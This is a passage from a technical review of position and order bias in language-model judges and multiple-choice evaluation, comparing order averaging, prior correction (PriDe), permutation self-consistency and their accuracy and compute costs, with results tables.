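| GPT-5-mini | 27.1% | 39.2% (12.8%) | 48.6% | 57.2% (32.3%) |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 25.2% | 38.6% (14.3%) | 23.7% | 31.4% (18.1%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53.2% | 69.8% (69.8%) | 32.7% | 30.8% (30.8%) |

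Adding an "equal" option reduced reversals in seven of the eight settings but raised total disagreement in six. The judges often answered "equal" in only one of the two orders, so their use of the option also depended on order. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered "equal" in only one of its 2,400 verdicts, yet its disagreement still rose by 17 points because mentioning the option made it choose the first summary more often.

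The "equal" option worked better when combined with what Zarei and colleagues call reflection. The judge first wrote an analysis of each summary without seeing the other, then used both analyses to compare the summaries on consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency. With both the option and reflection, disagreement was 11% to 36%, 44% to 65% lower than when the judges used the same four criteria with neither.

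Much of this consistency came from "equal" verdicts. Judges returned "equal" in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and picked the same winner in both on only 9% to 29%. A judge that always returned "equal" would be perfectly consistent but useless, so reports of disagreement should also give the share of pairs with the same winner in both orders. Without human labels, we can't tell how many of these pairs of summaries were equally good.

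### Scores from a rubric

Even when a judge scores one response at a time, the order of the possible scores can affect its choice. A rubric describes what each score from 1 to 5 means, and the judge picks the description that fits, much as it would answer a multiple-choice question. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* tested six open judges with the descriptions in different orders. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the score listed last 31% of the time and the score listed first 12% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite preference, choosing the last 17% of the time and the first 28%, and GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no preference.

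Averaging ten scores can help because changing the order moves each item through the slots, and because scoring the same item ten times smooths out random variation even if the order never changes. The experimenters therefore compared averages over ten passes in balanced orders (five rotations and their reversals), in random orders, and in the fixed order 1 to 5. The table shows how much higher the correlation with human ratings was for the balanced orders than for the fixed order. An asterisk marks differences whose 95% interval excludes zero.

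| Judge | Stories | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.075* | +0.083* |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.021 | +0.018* |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.009 | +0.050* |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +0.076* | +0.011 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.004 | +0.035* |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.070* | +0.027* |

Agreement with humans tends to improve more for strongly biased judges, but the paper goes too far in concluding that it improves only for them. Gemma-3-12B had the second-strongest position preference of the six judges but gained nothing on stories, while GPT-OSS-120B had the weakest and still gained slightly on summaries. Even after its position preference is removed, a judge can still view a story differently from a human reader.

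The fixed-order control is also weaker than it looks. The judges ran at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next token, so ten passes in the same order were almost identical. Together they recovered only 8% of the gain from ten balanced orders. Repetition alone therefore does not explain the gain, but the control does not show how much repeated passes help when the answers vary. One result suggests that they can sometimes help a lot. At higher temperatures, the correlation for Qwen3.5-9B on stories rose from 0.22 to 0.31 with no reduction in its position bias, although reordering had not helped this judge on stories. Temperature made little difference for the other five judges.

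Ten random orders did about as well as ten balanced ones. Three balanced orders gave 70% of the gain from ten, and five gave 87%.

When a judge scores several criteria in one prompt, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. Moving a criterion up or down the list changed its average score detectably in 58 of 60 tests, by as much as 0.80 points on the five-point scale. Averaging over orders of the score descriptions does not remove this effect, so a user who wants to remove both effects has to shuffle both lists.

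Small shifts in scores can change which response scores highest. With four candidate responses per prompt, switching from the fixed order to balanced orders changed the top scorer on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes may reflect ties, because the whole-number scores from the fixed order are close together and often equal. The experiment did not test whether the new top scorers were better responses.

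### Combining ranked lists

A judge that ranks a whole list returns an order of items rather than a choice. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Found in the Middle*, proposed a way to average such outputs, which they call permutation self-consistency:

1. Shuffle the list at random and ask the model to rank it.
2. Repeat this with new shuffles, for example 20 times.
3. Find the ranking with the smallest total Kendall distance to all the rankings the model returned.

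The Kendall distance between two rankings is the number of item pairs they put in opposite orders. It is 0 for identical rankings and 3 for a three-item ranking and its reverse.

One of their examples is the search query "what are shrews?" with three passages. One defines shrews (D), one describes how they use their noses to find prey (N), and one mentions that cats hunt them (C). The best ranking is D, N, C. Suppose the model returns N, C, D after the first shuffle, D, C, N after the second, and D, N, C after the third. The table gives the distance from every possible ranking to these three.

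| Candidate | To N, C, D | To D, C, N | To D, N, C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, N, C | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| D, C, N | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| N, D, C | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| N, C, D | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| C, D, N | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| C, N, D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

D, N, C has the smallest total, so it is the combined ranking. Two of the three outputs were wrong, but they misordered different pairs of passages, so each pair was in the right order in two of the three outputs.

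Several rankings can tie for the minimum. If a model returned every list in the order it received it, the three rotations of A, B, C would produce the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, which would tie with a total of 4. The rotations of the reversed list would produce a tie between the other three rankings. These ties come from the same precedence cycle, which random shuffles do not build in. Checking every ranking to find the exact minimum is impractical for long lists, but fast exact and approximate algorithms exist.

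Tang and colleagues prove that the combined ranking approaches the true one as the number of shuffles grows, provided that each output gets some of the pairs right and orders the remaining items at random. Real errors are not random in this way. If a model puts two items in the wrong order after most shuffles, the combined ranking will usually keep the mistake, just as a vote keeps an answer that stays wrong across shuffles.

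The original results are now mainly of historical interest. They are Kendall correlations with the correct order, scaled from −100 (complete reversal) to 100 (perfect match). The single-run figures are medians of 20 runs.

| Task | GPT-3.5, one run | GPT-3.5, 20 shuffles | GPT-4, one run | GPT-4, 20 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort ten sums by value | 64.0 | 75.2 | 83.5 | 89.6 |
| Put ten words in alphabetical order | 85.9 | 88.1 | 89.9 | 92.0 |
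| Unscramble sentences | 82.1 | 88.4 | 88.4 | 90.5 |

On these tasks the combined ranking was better than the best of the 20 individual runs, whereas on the 18- and 20-option questions the best single rotation beat the average. Different runs can get different parts of a ranking right.

The method also improved search rankings for 13 of 16 combinations of model and test set. When GPT-4 reordered the top 20 passages from a keyword search, a standard score for the quality of the first ten results rose from 60.9 to 64.9 on one set of queries and from 57.8 to 62.5 on another. Results were mixed for RankVicuna, whose training had included shuffled lists. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, five shuffles gave about two-thirds of the gain from 20.

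A later experiment suggests that the more accurate way to ask for a ranking may also be more sensitive to order. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rank responses either directly or by first stating its preference for each pair. The direct rankings agreed better with the reference preferences on all three datasets (on one, 86.1% against 80.4% for the pairwise preferences), but they also showed the most position bias. Wang and colleagues did not average over shuffled orders, so it is unknown how much of this bias averaging would remove.

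### Many items in one prompt

A judge can also rate a whole batch of items in one pass, for example by accepting or rejecting each of 30 research proposals in turn. Every verdict is then part of the text that the judge reads before giving the next one. Li and Ding, whose finding that Gemini 2.5 Flash accepts fewer proposals after an acceptance came up earlier, built a statistical model of this dependence. In its simplest form,

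log-odds of acceptance = θ + β · (1 if the previous item was accepted) + γ · (1 if the item comes first) + u

where θ is the quality of the item in the judge's view and u is how lenient the judge is in that batch.

Li and Ding fitted the model to 200 random orders of the same 30 proposals for each of three judges. β was negative for all three, at −0.53 for Gemini and −1.06 for Claude Haiku 4.5. For Claude, this means that accepting one proposal cut the odds of accepting the next by about 65%. For Claude and GPT-5.4-mini, each verdict depended on the previous three, so the full model has a separate term for each of them. Li and Ding then used the fitted models to predict how verdicts would follow one another in 100 new batches, and 34 of 36 observed frequencies fell within the 95% prediction intervals.

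Averaging still works for finding the best item. Over many random orders, all items follow acceptances and rejections at similar rates, so the best item has the highest acceptance rate if its lead is large enough. Williams orders can improve on random orders because they balance both slots and neighbors. Li and Ding simulated this with six items, using the values they had fitted for two of the judges. The figures show how often the best item ranked first.

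| Passes | Claude Haiku 4.5, random | Claude Haiku 4.5, Williams | Gemini 2.5 Flash, random | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Williams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 46.7% | 47.9% | 44.6% | 44.1% |
| 12 | 48.0% | 49.9% | 47.8% | 47.7% |
| 18 | 48.1% | 51.2% | 49.8% | 49.3% |

The simulation shrinks the best item's lead as passes are added, so comparing rows does not measure the benefit of more passes. Williams orders helped by 1 to 3 points with the Claude values and not at all with the Gemini ones, because acceptance rates vary more between slots with the Claude values. Among six equally good items, the simulated Claude judge accepts the first 91% of the time, the second 42% and the rest about half the time, while the simulated Gemini judge accepts 66% to 70% in every slot. Most of the unevenness is in the first slot, so the benefit of Williams orders shrinks as batches get longer. Fitting the model to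 randomly ordered batches worked about as well as Williams orders, with 49.6% to 51.3% correct for the Claude values.

### Comparing two groups of items

Averages can mislead when they are used to compare two groups, such as the outputs of competing methods. Suppose group A has two items with qualities of −1 and 3 on the log-odds scale, and group B has two items that both have a quality of 1. Without order effects, the judge accepts the items in A with probabilities of 0.27 and 0.95, which average 0.61, and each item in B with a probability of 0.73. Group B looks clearly better, although both groups have an average quality of 1.

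This happens because acceptance rates cannot exceed 100%. Raising an item's quality from 1 to 3 adds 22 points to its acceptance rate, while lowering it from 1 to −1 takes away 46. A difference in spread between the groups can therefore look like a difference in quality. When most items are below the acceptance threshold, the effect reverses and the more varied group looks better. Shuffling does not help because the order does not cause the effect, and extra passes only make the estimates of the misleading rates more precise.

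Li and Ding simulated two groups of 15 items with equal average quality but very different spreads. A test based on average acceptance rates falsely detected a difference in 18% of cases with 30 passes and in 55% with 150, when the error rate should have been 5%. They propose fitting the model to the same randomly ordered batches and comparing the groups' average θ. A standard test on the fitted values falsely detected a difference in 4% to 6% of cases, and it detected real differences about as often as the test on acceptance rates.

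The simple average, here the acceptance rate, is the right measure for a user who wants to know how many proposals will pass the judge, because Group B does have more items accepted. It is wrong only for a user who wants to compare average quality on the log-odds scale, which is how Li and Ding define a better group.

They also tried both approaches on real data. Two statistical methods had each proposed 15 distinctive links between technical terms. Three judges rated the links in 160 shuffled batches, deciding whether each one was meaningful. An earlier human assessment had favored one of the methods.

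| Judge | Average acceptance rates | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | agrees with the humans | agrees with the humans |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | inconclusive | agrees with the humans |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | significantly favors the other method | inconclusive |

With GPT-5.4-mini, the fitted model also reached the same level of confidence with about half as many batches. This is a single example, and the human assessment comes from the 2020 paper by Li et al. that introduced the favored method. The fitted model covers only yes-or-no ratings. Scores from 1 to 5 can hit a similar ceiling, but correcting for it would need a different model.

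## Accuracy and stability of the two approaches compared

When Zheng and colleagues introduced PriDe in 2023, they compared it with order averaging on 20 models, mostly early Llama, Vicuna and Falcon models. To give both methods the same amount of compute, they applied order averaging to only some of the questions, rotating the options for those and leaving the other answers uncorrected. PriDe also rotates the options for only some of the questions, but it corrects the rest, so with equal compute it has an advantage whenever the correction helps.

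The table shows average accuracy gains on MMLU in percentage points. The last column is the 4.9-point gain from full rotation multiplied by the share of questions that can be rotated within each budget.

| Passes per question | Share rotated | PriDe | Partial averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 5% | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 2.2 | 40% | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 3.4 | 80% | 4.1 | 3.9 |

PriDe is clearly the better method when compute is limited. With more compute, most of its gain comes from the questions whose options it rotates. Rotating the options raises accuracy almost five times as much as correction alone, which adds about 1 point at every level of compute.

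The methods look closer when judged by RStd, the spread of accuracy across letters, which was the main measure in this experiment. On ARC-Challenge, PriDe with a 5% sample achieved about two-thirds of a full rotation's reduction in RStd (5.6 points against 8.6) but less than a quarter of its accuracy gain (1.3 points against 5.7). Zheng and colleagues say they designed PriDe to reduce bias rather than to raise accuracy. But on the same benchmark, PriDe increased the RStd of Llama-2-70B, which was already fairly balanced, from 2.3 to 5.2.

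### Different measures, different winners

Ok and colleagues compared the methods on ten benchmarks with at least three options and up to 41 open models. For averaging, they used the reversal product, which multiplies each option's probability under one order by its probability under the reversed order and picks the option with the highest product. Averaging the log probabilities would pick the same option. The reversal product takes two passes per answer, while PriDe takes one, plus the computation needed to estimate the prior.

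Each method was applied to every rotation of a question to test how much its answers still depended on the starting order. A second measure, rank reversals, is the share of model pairs whose order by accuracy changes between rotations of the benchmark. The mean-probability prior in the table is the variant that divides by each letter's average probability.

| Method | Placement range (points) | Rank reversals | Accuracy gain (points) | Added stable-wrong answers (points) |
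|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.7 | 15.4% | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 | 15.4% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Mean-probability prior | 8.2 | 15.4% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reversal product | 8.2 | 10.6% | 2.8 | 6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal product | 5.3 | 10.6% | 2.9 | 6.6 |
| Mean-probability prior, then reversal product | 4.6 | 10.5% | 2.9 | 6.8 |

The reversal product, which needs a second pass, clearly outperformed PriDe on flip rate but showed little advantage on placement range or RStd. Both methods lowered RStd from 6.4 to 3.6 points. The reversal product stopped 15.9% of questions from flipping and made 0.9% start, whereas PriDe stopped about as many questions from flipping as it made start.

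The measures disagree because the bias score depends on both how often answers change and which letters they change to, and each method mainly affects one of the two. Rank reversals depend on how often answers change. If a benchmark's correct answers are spread across the letters, rotating the options keeps them spread, so a fixed preference for A gains about as many correct answers as it loses. The total score therefore changes mainly because individual answers change, and PriDe doesn't prevent most of those changes. Moving every correct answer to D is different because a fixed letter preference then affects all the questions in the same direction.

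PriDe can even outperform the reversal product on that test. On a smaller group of models and benchmarks, where Ok and colleagues had results for all 24 orders of four options, the placement range was about 26 points before correction. PriDe cut it by 18.3 points and the reversal product by 11.6. But the flip rate, about 45% before correction, fell by only 0.1 points with PriDe, compared with 9.7 with the reversal product. Among questions that were stable over the rotations after correction, 15.8% with PriDe and 4.6% with the reversal product still flipped in another balanced set of four orders.

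PriDe can look harmful on measures based on probabilities. Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, calculate the variance of each option's probability over all K! orders and average it over the options, which gives the order variance divided by K. In their experiments, as Ok and colleagues summarize them, PriDe lowered RStd on average but raised both this measure and a measure of the mismatch between how often each letter is correct and how often the model chooses it.

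A correction can increase the variance, as one of the earlier two-option examples shows. Option X had probabilities of 0.65 and 0.55 in the two orders, because this question's first-slot bonus was only 0.2. Subtracting the shared estimate of 1.0 changed them to 0.40 and 0.77, which raised the variance from 0.002 to 0.034. Guda and colleagues say more generally that applying one calibration to every order cannot ensure consistent answers.

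The flip rate has its own limitation for comparing methods. A vote over a fixed set of orders gives the same answer whichever of those orders the user starts from, so its flip rate over that set is zero by construction. Ok and colleagues used the reversal product partly because its answers can still change between rotations.

### More stable wrong answers

The reversal product raised the share of stable-wrong questions by 6.2 points, more than twice its gain in accuracy. Most of this increase comes from removing flips, so it is less serious than it looks.

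Of the questions whose answers stopped flipping, about 61% ended up right and 39% wrong (roughly 9.7% and 6.2% of all questions). Accuracy rose by only 2.8 points because the model had already answered many of these questions correctly in some orders. If the whole gain came from these questions, accuracy on them rose from about 44% to 61%.

Of the few questions whose answers stopped flipping under PriDe, 38% became stable-wrong. This share was between 38% and 40% for every correction and combination tested, so the answers PriDe stabilizes are no more likely to be correct than those averaging stabilizes. Averaging adds more stable-wrong answers because it stabilizes more answers overall.

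For nine in ten of the questions whose answers became stable but wrong after averaging, the final answer was the option the model had already chosen most often over the rotations and their reversals. On about two in five of these questions, the model had already been wrong in every rotation, switching between wrong options, so averaging did not reduce accuracy on them.

Averaging removes a warning that the model is unsure. Asking the question again in another order could reveal this before, but after averaging, the same wrong answer tends to come back. Keeping the separate outputs preserves the warning without extra computation. Averaging probabilities also preserves some of it, as lower confidence.

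### Using both methods

Applying prior correction and then the reversal product narrowed the placement range to about 5 points, a smaller range than either method produced alone. The combination was barely more accurate than the reversal product alone and did not reduce rank reversals further. It narrows the range because dividing by the prior removes much of the letter preference that reversal leaves in place.

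After a full rotation, there is nothing left for a shared prior to correct if the user averages logarithms. Let L(j) be the prior for letter j and j(t,i) the letter at which option i stands in rotation t. Dividing every pass by the prior before averaging gives

(1/K) · Σ [log p_t(i) − log L(j(t,i))] = (1/K) · Σ log p_t(i) − (1/K) · [log L(1) + … + log L(K)].

The last term is the same for every option, so the correction does not change the answer. This is also true for any set of orders that puts each option in each slot equally often. However, the correction can change the answer when probabilities are averaged. In the earlier three-option example, strong slot bonuses made the averaged probabilities favor P, although Q had the better content. Removing the bonuses first would put Q ahead in every order.

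Zheng and colleagues also combined PriDe with averages over two or three rotations, but they gave some questions the average and the rest the prior correction. They report that this mixture was more effective for the compute it used than averaging over two or three orders for a share of the questions and leaving the rest uncorrected. Ok and colleagues' combination instead improves the answer to each question.

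### Results on newer models

The comparisons so far mostly involve models from 2023 to 2025. Yuan and Yuan included PriDe in their tests of newer open models, estimating the prior on 100 separate questions. The table shows percent accuracy on six-option MMLU-Pro questions.

| Model | One pass | PriDe | Six random orders | Six-order rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.0 | 63.6 | 68.3 | 68.9 |
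| Gemma-4-31B | 69.8 | 70.8 | 74.1 | 75.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 39.2 | 39.1 | 44.1 | 45.1 |
| Nemotron-3-30B | 49.5 | 52.3 | 55.2 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.4 | 60.0 | 63.1 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.9 | 42.4 | 44.5 | 47.6 |

PriDe did not improve on a single pass for Qwen3.8-27B or Olmo-3-7B. Its scores fell by 0.4 and 0.1 points, respectively, too little to show that it did harm. On the other four models in the table, it achieved 13% to 40% of the gain from a rotation. It also improved on a single pass for the seventh model, Olmo-Hybrid-7B. Every six-pass average beat PriDe on all seven models.

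PriDe tended to gain more on models whose order sensitivity came mainly from slot preferences. A rotation, which removes every slot preference, left the smallest shares of order variance on Llama-3.1-8B and Nemotron-3-30B, where PriDe had its two largest gains in the table. The rotation left the largest share on Qwen3.8-27B, where PriDe did worst. With so few models, this pattern is only suggestive.

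When the models judged four candidate responses from RewardBench 2, the results were more mixed. The prior came from 64 separate comparisons.

| Judge | One pass | PriDe | An order and its reversal | Two adjacent rotations | Four-order rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83.9 | 83.9 | 85.2 | 85.0 | 86.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 82.2 | 82.6 | 84.4 | 84.0 | 84.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1 | 54.4 | 58.4 | 53.7 | 61.9 |
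| Olmo-Hybrid-7B | 55.1 | 59.9 | 58.4 | 60.7 | 65.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 42.8 | 44.3 | 47.4 | 46.1 | 51.6 |

PriDe with one pass beat a two-pass average on two judges. On Olmo-Hybrid-7B, it was 1.5 points ahead of averaging an order and its reversal, and on Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.7 points ahead of averaging two adjacent rotations. Neither pair of orders balances the slots, so a strong slot preference can survive the average. PriDe came close to the full rotation only on Gemma-4-31B, where it was 1.9 points behind. For the two strongest judges, PriDe added at most 0.4 points.

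Averaging does not guarantee better accuracy on every kind of task. In *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions*, Zhang (2026) tested seven models that answer questions about images. In every complete comparison, rotating the options lowered the share of answers that changed when their order was reversed, but whether accuracy improved depended on the model family.

### When only the answer text is available

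Prior correction needs letter probabilities, so a user of a text-only service has to compare averaging with alternatives that don't. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) tested several of these through commercial services, using 1,140 MMLU questions. One method shows the model a single option at a time and asks for a score from 0 to 100. Another asks the model to answer without seeing the options, then to match its answer to one of them. The table shows accuracy in percent, with unreadable answers counted as wrong.

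| Method | Calls | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1 | 59.1 | 74.3 | 84.5 | 81.8 |
| Vote over four rotations | 4 | 61.9 | 75.2 | 85.4 | 82.1 |
| Options scored one at a time | 4 | 55.9 | 67.5 | 85.9 | 82.5 |
| Answer first, then match | 2 | 59.4 | 68.5 | 83.1 | 81.6 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 1 | 65.6 | 75.3 | 86.8 | 89.1 |
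| Reasoning, vote over four rotations | 4 | 70.7 | 78.4 | 90.3 | 88.9 |

Without reasoning, voting gained 0.3 to 2.8 points. Some of the gain for Claude Haiku 4.5 may be unrelated to order, because 35 of its direct answers were unreadable and the vote could use its answers from other rotations instead. A single pass with reasoning matched the four-pass vote on Qwen2.5-7B and beat it on the other three models, though it also generates more text.

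Removing order sensitivity is not enough to raise accuracy. Scoring options one at a time makes order irrelevant, but it lowered the accuracy of the two smaller models by 3 to 7 points. It also cannot handle options such as "all of the above", and for about a fifth of those models' questions, the result depended on how a tie was broken. A more extreme variant hid the options and matched the model's answer to them by text similarity. Its flip rate was zero, but GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell to 46.7%.

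### Why averaging gains more accuracy

A better estimate of the shared letter preference would probably not close the gap. Ok and colleagues found that correcting with the estimated prior raised accuracy by 0.47 points, while correcting with a scrambled one lowered it by 0.58, so the preference is real and removing it helps. But the reversal product, which leaves about half of that preference in place with four options, still gained more than five times as much accuracy as PriDe. Removing more of the preference before averaging added only 0.1 points, so most of the benefit must come from something other than removing the preference.

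Each question may have its own order effects, which a shared prior cannot fit. Zheng and colleagues' counts of changed answers on MMLU support this. On average across their 20 models, PriDe changed about 18% of answers and rotation changed about 36%. For every 100 changed answers, the number of correct answers rose by about 5 or 6 with PriDe and about 14 with rotation.

Rotation also changed answers that the model had given with more confidence. With gpt-3.5-turbo, the answers that rotation changed had an average probability of 0.63 before correction, compared with 0.46 for those that PriDe changed. The more likely explanation is that order affects some questions much more than others. A preference shared across questions and strong enough to explain the more confident mistakes would also distort many other answers, and the estimated prior would reflect it.

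The other possibility, which Zheng and colleagues suggested, is that each order acts like a separate expert, and combining several imperfect opinions is better than relying on one. This benefit has an exact form for squared error. Let p_1 to p_m be the option probabilities from m passes, P their average, and y the correct answer written as a list of zeros with a single one. Then

average of ‖p_t − y‖² = ‖P − y‖² + average of ‖p_t − P‖².

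The more the passes disagree, the more the average improves on a typical pass. The cause of the disagreement does not matter.

In the last three orders of the radiator question, the model chose a different wrong option each time. Averaging the three passes lowers the squared error from 0.73, the mean for a single pass, to 0.48.

Squared error always improves in this way, but accuracy does not. Suppose two options are close, and each order adds a normally distributed random amount to the difference between their scores. Suppose also that the content favors one option by half the standard deviation of that amount.

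| The content favors | Correct, one pass | Correct, two passes | Correct, four passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| the right option | 69% | 76% | 84% |
| the wrong option | 31% | 24% | 16% |

If the content favors the right option on 60% of such questions, accuracy rises from 54% with one pass to 57% with four. Answers become more consistent whether the content favors the right option or the wrong one, so the number of consistently wrong answers rises too, as in Ok and colleagues' results.

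Hanna and Feng's results with reasoning are the best evidence that combining different readings helps even when there is little letter preference to cancel. When Llama-3.1-8B reasoned before answering, its RStd was only 0.8 points, so it had little overall letter preference. Yet 53% of its questions still flipped, and voting over four rotations raised accuracy by 5.1 points, compared with 2.8 without reasoning. Voting also gained more with reasoning on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5-7B, contrary to the expectation that reasoning reduces the benefit of averaging. This is likely because each order leads the model to write a different chain of reasoning, with different mistakes. Voting over repeated runs in one order might therefore provide some of the gain, but Hanna and Feng did not combine such runs into a vote.

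That explanation does not apply to the experiments that read letter probabilities directly, because repeating the same prompt gives the same result. Any gain in those experiments comes from changing the order, which could either cancel a slot preference specific to the question or average out irregular effects. With two options, these two effects cannot be told apart, because any two values of X's log-odds can be written as a content lead with a slot bonus added in one order and subtracted in the other. A question-specific preference therefore always fits perfectly.

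With more answer options, an experiment could separate the two explanations by estimating each question's own letter prior from one rotation, then using it to correct a single pass in an order outside that rotation. If the corrected pass was about as accurate as the full average, slot preferences specific to each question would explain most of the gap. If it was much less accurate, irregular effects would be the more likely cause.

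## What the extra passes cost

Averaging over m orders takes m passes per question. PriDe runs a share a of the questions in all K rotations and every other question once, so its average cost per question is

aK + (1 − a) = 1 + a(K − 1) passes.

The table gives the number of passes for 10,000 questions.

| Method | Four options | Six options |
|---|---|---|
| One pass each | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| PriDe, 5% sample | 11,500 | 12,500 |
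| An order and its reversal | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Rotation or Williams orders | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| All orders | 240,000 | 7,200,000 |

Each additional option adds 10,000 passes to a rotation and only 500 to PriDe.

PriDe needs even fewer passes per question if the user reuses the prior on more questions. If the same 500 sampled questions supply the prior for 100,000 questions instead of 10,000, the total is 101,500 passes with four options and 102,500 with six, or about 1.02 and 1.03 per question, while a rotation takes 400,000 and 600,000. A smaller sample may also be enough. Yuan and Yuan used 100 six-option questions, which take only 600 passes, so estimating the prior again for a new subject with a sample of that size adds few passes.

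PriDe loses its advantage over voting across a rotation when a service returns only text. With the 100 sampled answers per prompt that Zheng and colleagues used, PriDe would need 1.15 million answers for 10,000 four-option questions, while the vote would need 40,000.

### Long prompts and long answers

The number of passes is a good measure of compute only if each pass takes about the same amount. *PrefixBench-H100* (2026), a study of serving speed, describes two phases in how a model handles a request. The model first reads all the tokens of the prompt in parallel, at a speed that depends mainly on how fast the hardware can do arithmetic. It then writes its answer one token at a time, at a speed that depends mainly on how fast the hardware can move data from memory. A pass that returns a single letter is almost all reading, whereas a pass with written reasoning can be mostly writing.

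*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) lists Amazon's September 2026 prices for three Qwen3 models. Amazon charged four to eight times as much for a written token as for a prompt token. The paper's 211,386 judge responses cost about $288, or 0.14 cents each. The prompts averaged about 7,550 tokens and the answers about 59, so the prompts accounted for about 96% of the cost.

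With a short exam question, by contrast, reasoning costs far more than the prompt. At the listed price for the largest of the three models ($0.22 per million prompt tokens and $0.88 per million written ones), a 150-token question with a one-letter answer costs about 0.0034 cents. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning first, the pass costs 0.091 cents, or 27 times as much. For that money, a user could run all 24 orders of a four-option question without reasoning. Hanna and Feng found that one pass with reasoning matched or beat a four-order vote, but for a question this short, reasoning is not the cheaper choice. With the 7,550-token prompt, the same reasoning would raise the price by only about half.

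### Running the orders together

The passes for one question do not depend on each other, so a user with spare hardware can run them at the same time and wait only for the slowest. The choice of orders makes little difference to this wait. When Yuan and Yuan compared Williams orders with the same number of passes in random reversal pairs, using batches of fixed size, the 95th percentile of response time differed by at most 0.5% on each of the seven models.

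Running the orders in one batch can also reduce the total work. The hardware reads the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) from memory on every pass, but a batch of prompts can share one reading. Khan and colleagues point out that four batched orders therefore require no more weight reading than one, and they conclude that anyone who can batch the orders should average over them.

This is too optimistic as a general rule. As Khan and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in their paper, arithmetic is often the bottleneck when a graphics processor (GPU) processes prompts, and four prompts take about four times as much arithmetic as one, even in one batch. The extra orders add the least time when the prompts are short and the machine would otherwise be partly idle. On a busy server, they take capacity that other requests could have used.

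PriDe also takes time before it can correct its first answer. Guda and colleagues measured this delay on three sets of questions, estimating the prior from 10% of the data.

| Questions | Options | Test questions | Estimating the prior | Estimation time per test question | One corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 1,172 | 52.5 s | 0.045 s | 0.042 s |
| MedMCQA (medical exams) | 4 | 4,183 | 248.3 s | 0.059 s | 0.037 s |
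| QASC (school science) | 8 | 926 | 87.2 s | 0.094 s | 0.037 s |

Estimating the prior took longer than answering all the test questions. For a 10% sample, the pass formula predicts only 30% more passes with four options and 70% more with eight. Guda and colleagues do not explain the difference, which may be due to their implementation. The estimation time grows with the size of the dataset, as they note, but only because they sample a fixed percentage of it. Sampling a fixed number of questions would take the same time for a dataset of any size.

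### What a cache can reuse

The K prompts for a question share most of their text, so some of the computation is redundant. As a model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache and uses them to process later tokens. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes prefix caching, in which a system saves these results and reuses them for later prompts that begin with exactly the same tokens.

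The model's results for each token depend on all the tokens before it. If a prompt gives the question before the options, the system can reuse the results for the question in every order, but it has to recompute everything from the first option that has changed place. In a rotation, each order starts with a different option, so the orders share only the question. A user who runs all 24 orders can save a little more, because orders that begin with the same options can share the results for those too. This leaves 64 options to process instead of 96.

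Guda and colleagues built a version of order averaging on this idea. The model processes the question and any accompanying text once, then processes the k arrangements of the options against the stored results. If s is the share of the prompt that comes before the options, their formula for the proportion of tokens saved becomes

s · (k − 1) / k.

The tokens processed are then equivalent to 1 + (k − 1)(1 − s) full passes.

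| Share of the prompt before the options | Two orders | Four orders | 24 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 4.0 | 24.0 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 3.3 |

If the shared text makes up nine-tenths of the prompt, as it might with a long document and four short options, a full rotation with a cache takes only a little more prompt processing than PriDe without one.

Guda and colleagues tested their method with up to 24 orders on three models of about 3 billion parameters and four sets of questions. It saved 36% to 55% of the tokens and 84% to 95% of the time. The token savings are too small to explain the time savings, most of which probably came from running the orders as a batch. If the baseline ran 24 separate passes, a 93% saving means all 24 orders took about as long as 1.7 passes. The tests ran small models on a 48-gigabyte GPU, which leaves a lot of memory for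 a batch.

The benefit of caching alone depends on how much text the prompts share and on when they run. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reusing about 3,000 tokens across 40 queries made the average query 5.4 to 8.3 times faster. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reusing about 1,500 tokens from one batch to the next saved 26% of the time, but reusing short conversation histories saved only 0.5%. An exam question is usually much shorter than 1,500 tokens, so caching it probably saves little time unless the prompt also contains a passage or worked examples. *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) found that caching sped up models with at least 14 billion parameters but slowed down those with 7 billion. However, in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, which used newer software and a different workload, caching raised the throughput of an 8-billion-parameter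 model to 1.74 times what it was without caching.

*What Broke & Why* also found almost no benefit from caching when identical prompts ran in one batch, because the software already shared the work. Reordering a question changes the prompt, so this result does not directly apply to shuffled orders. *ZeRO-Prefill* (2026) describes how a system can process a batch of prompts that share only their beginning by computing that part once.

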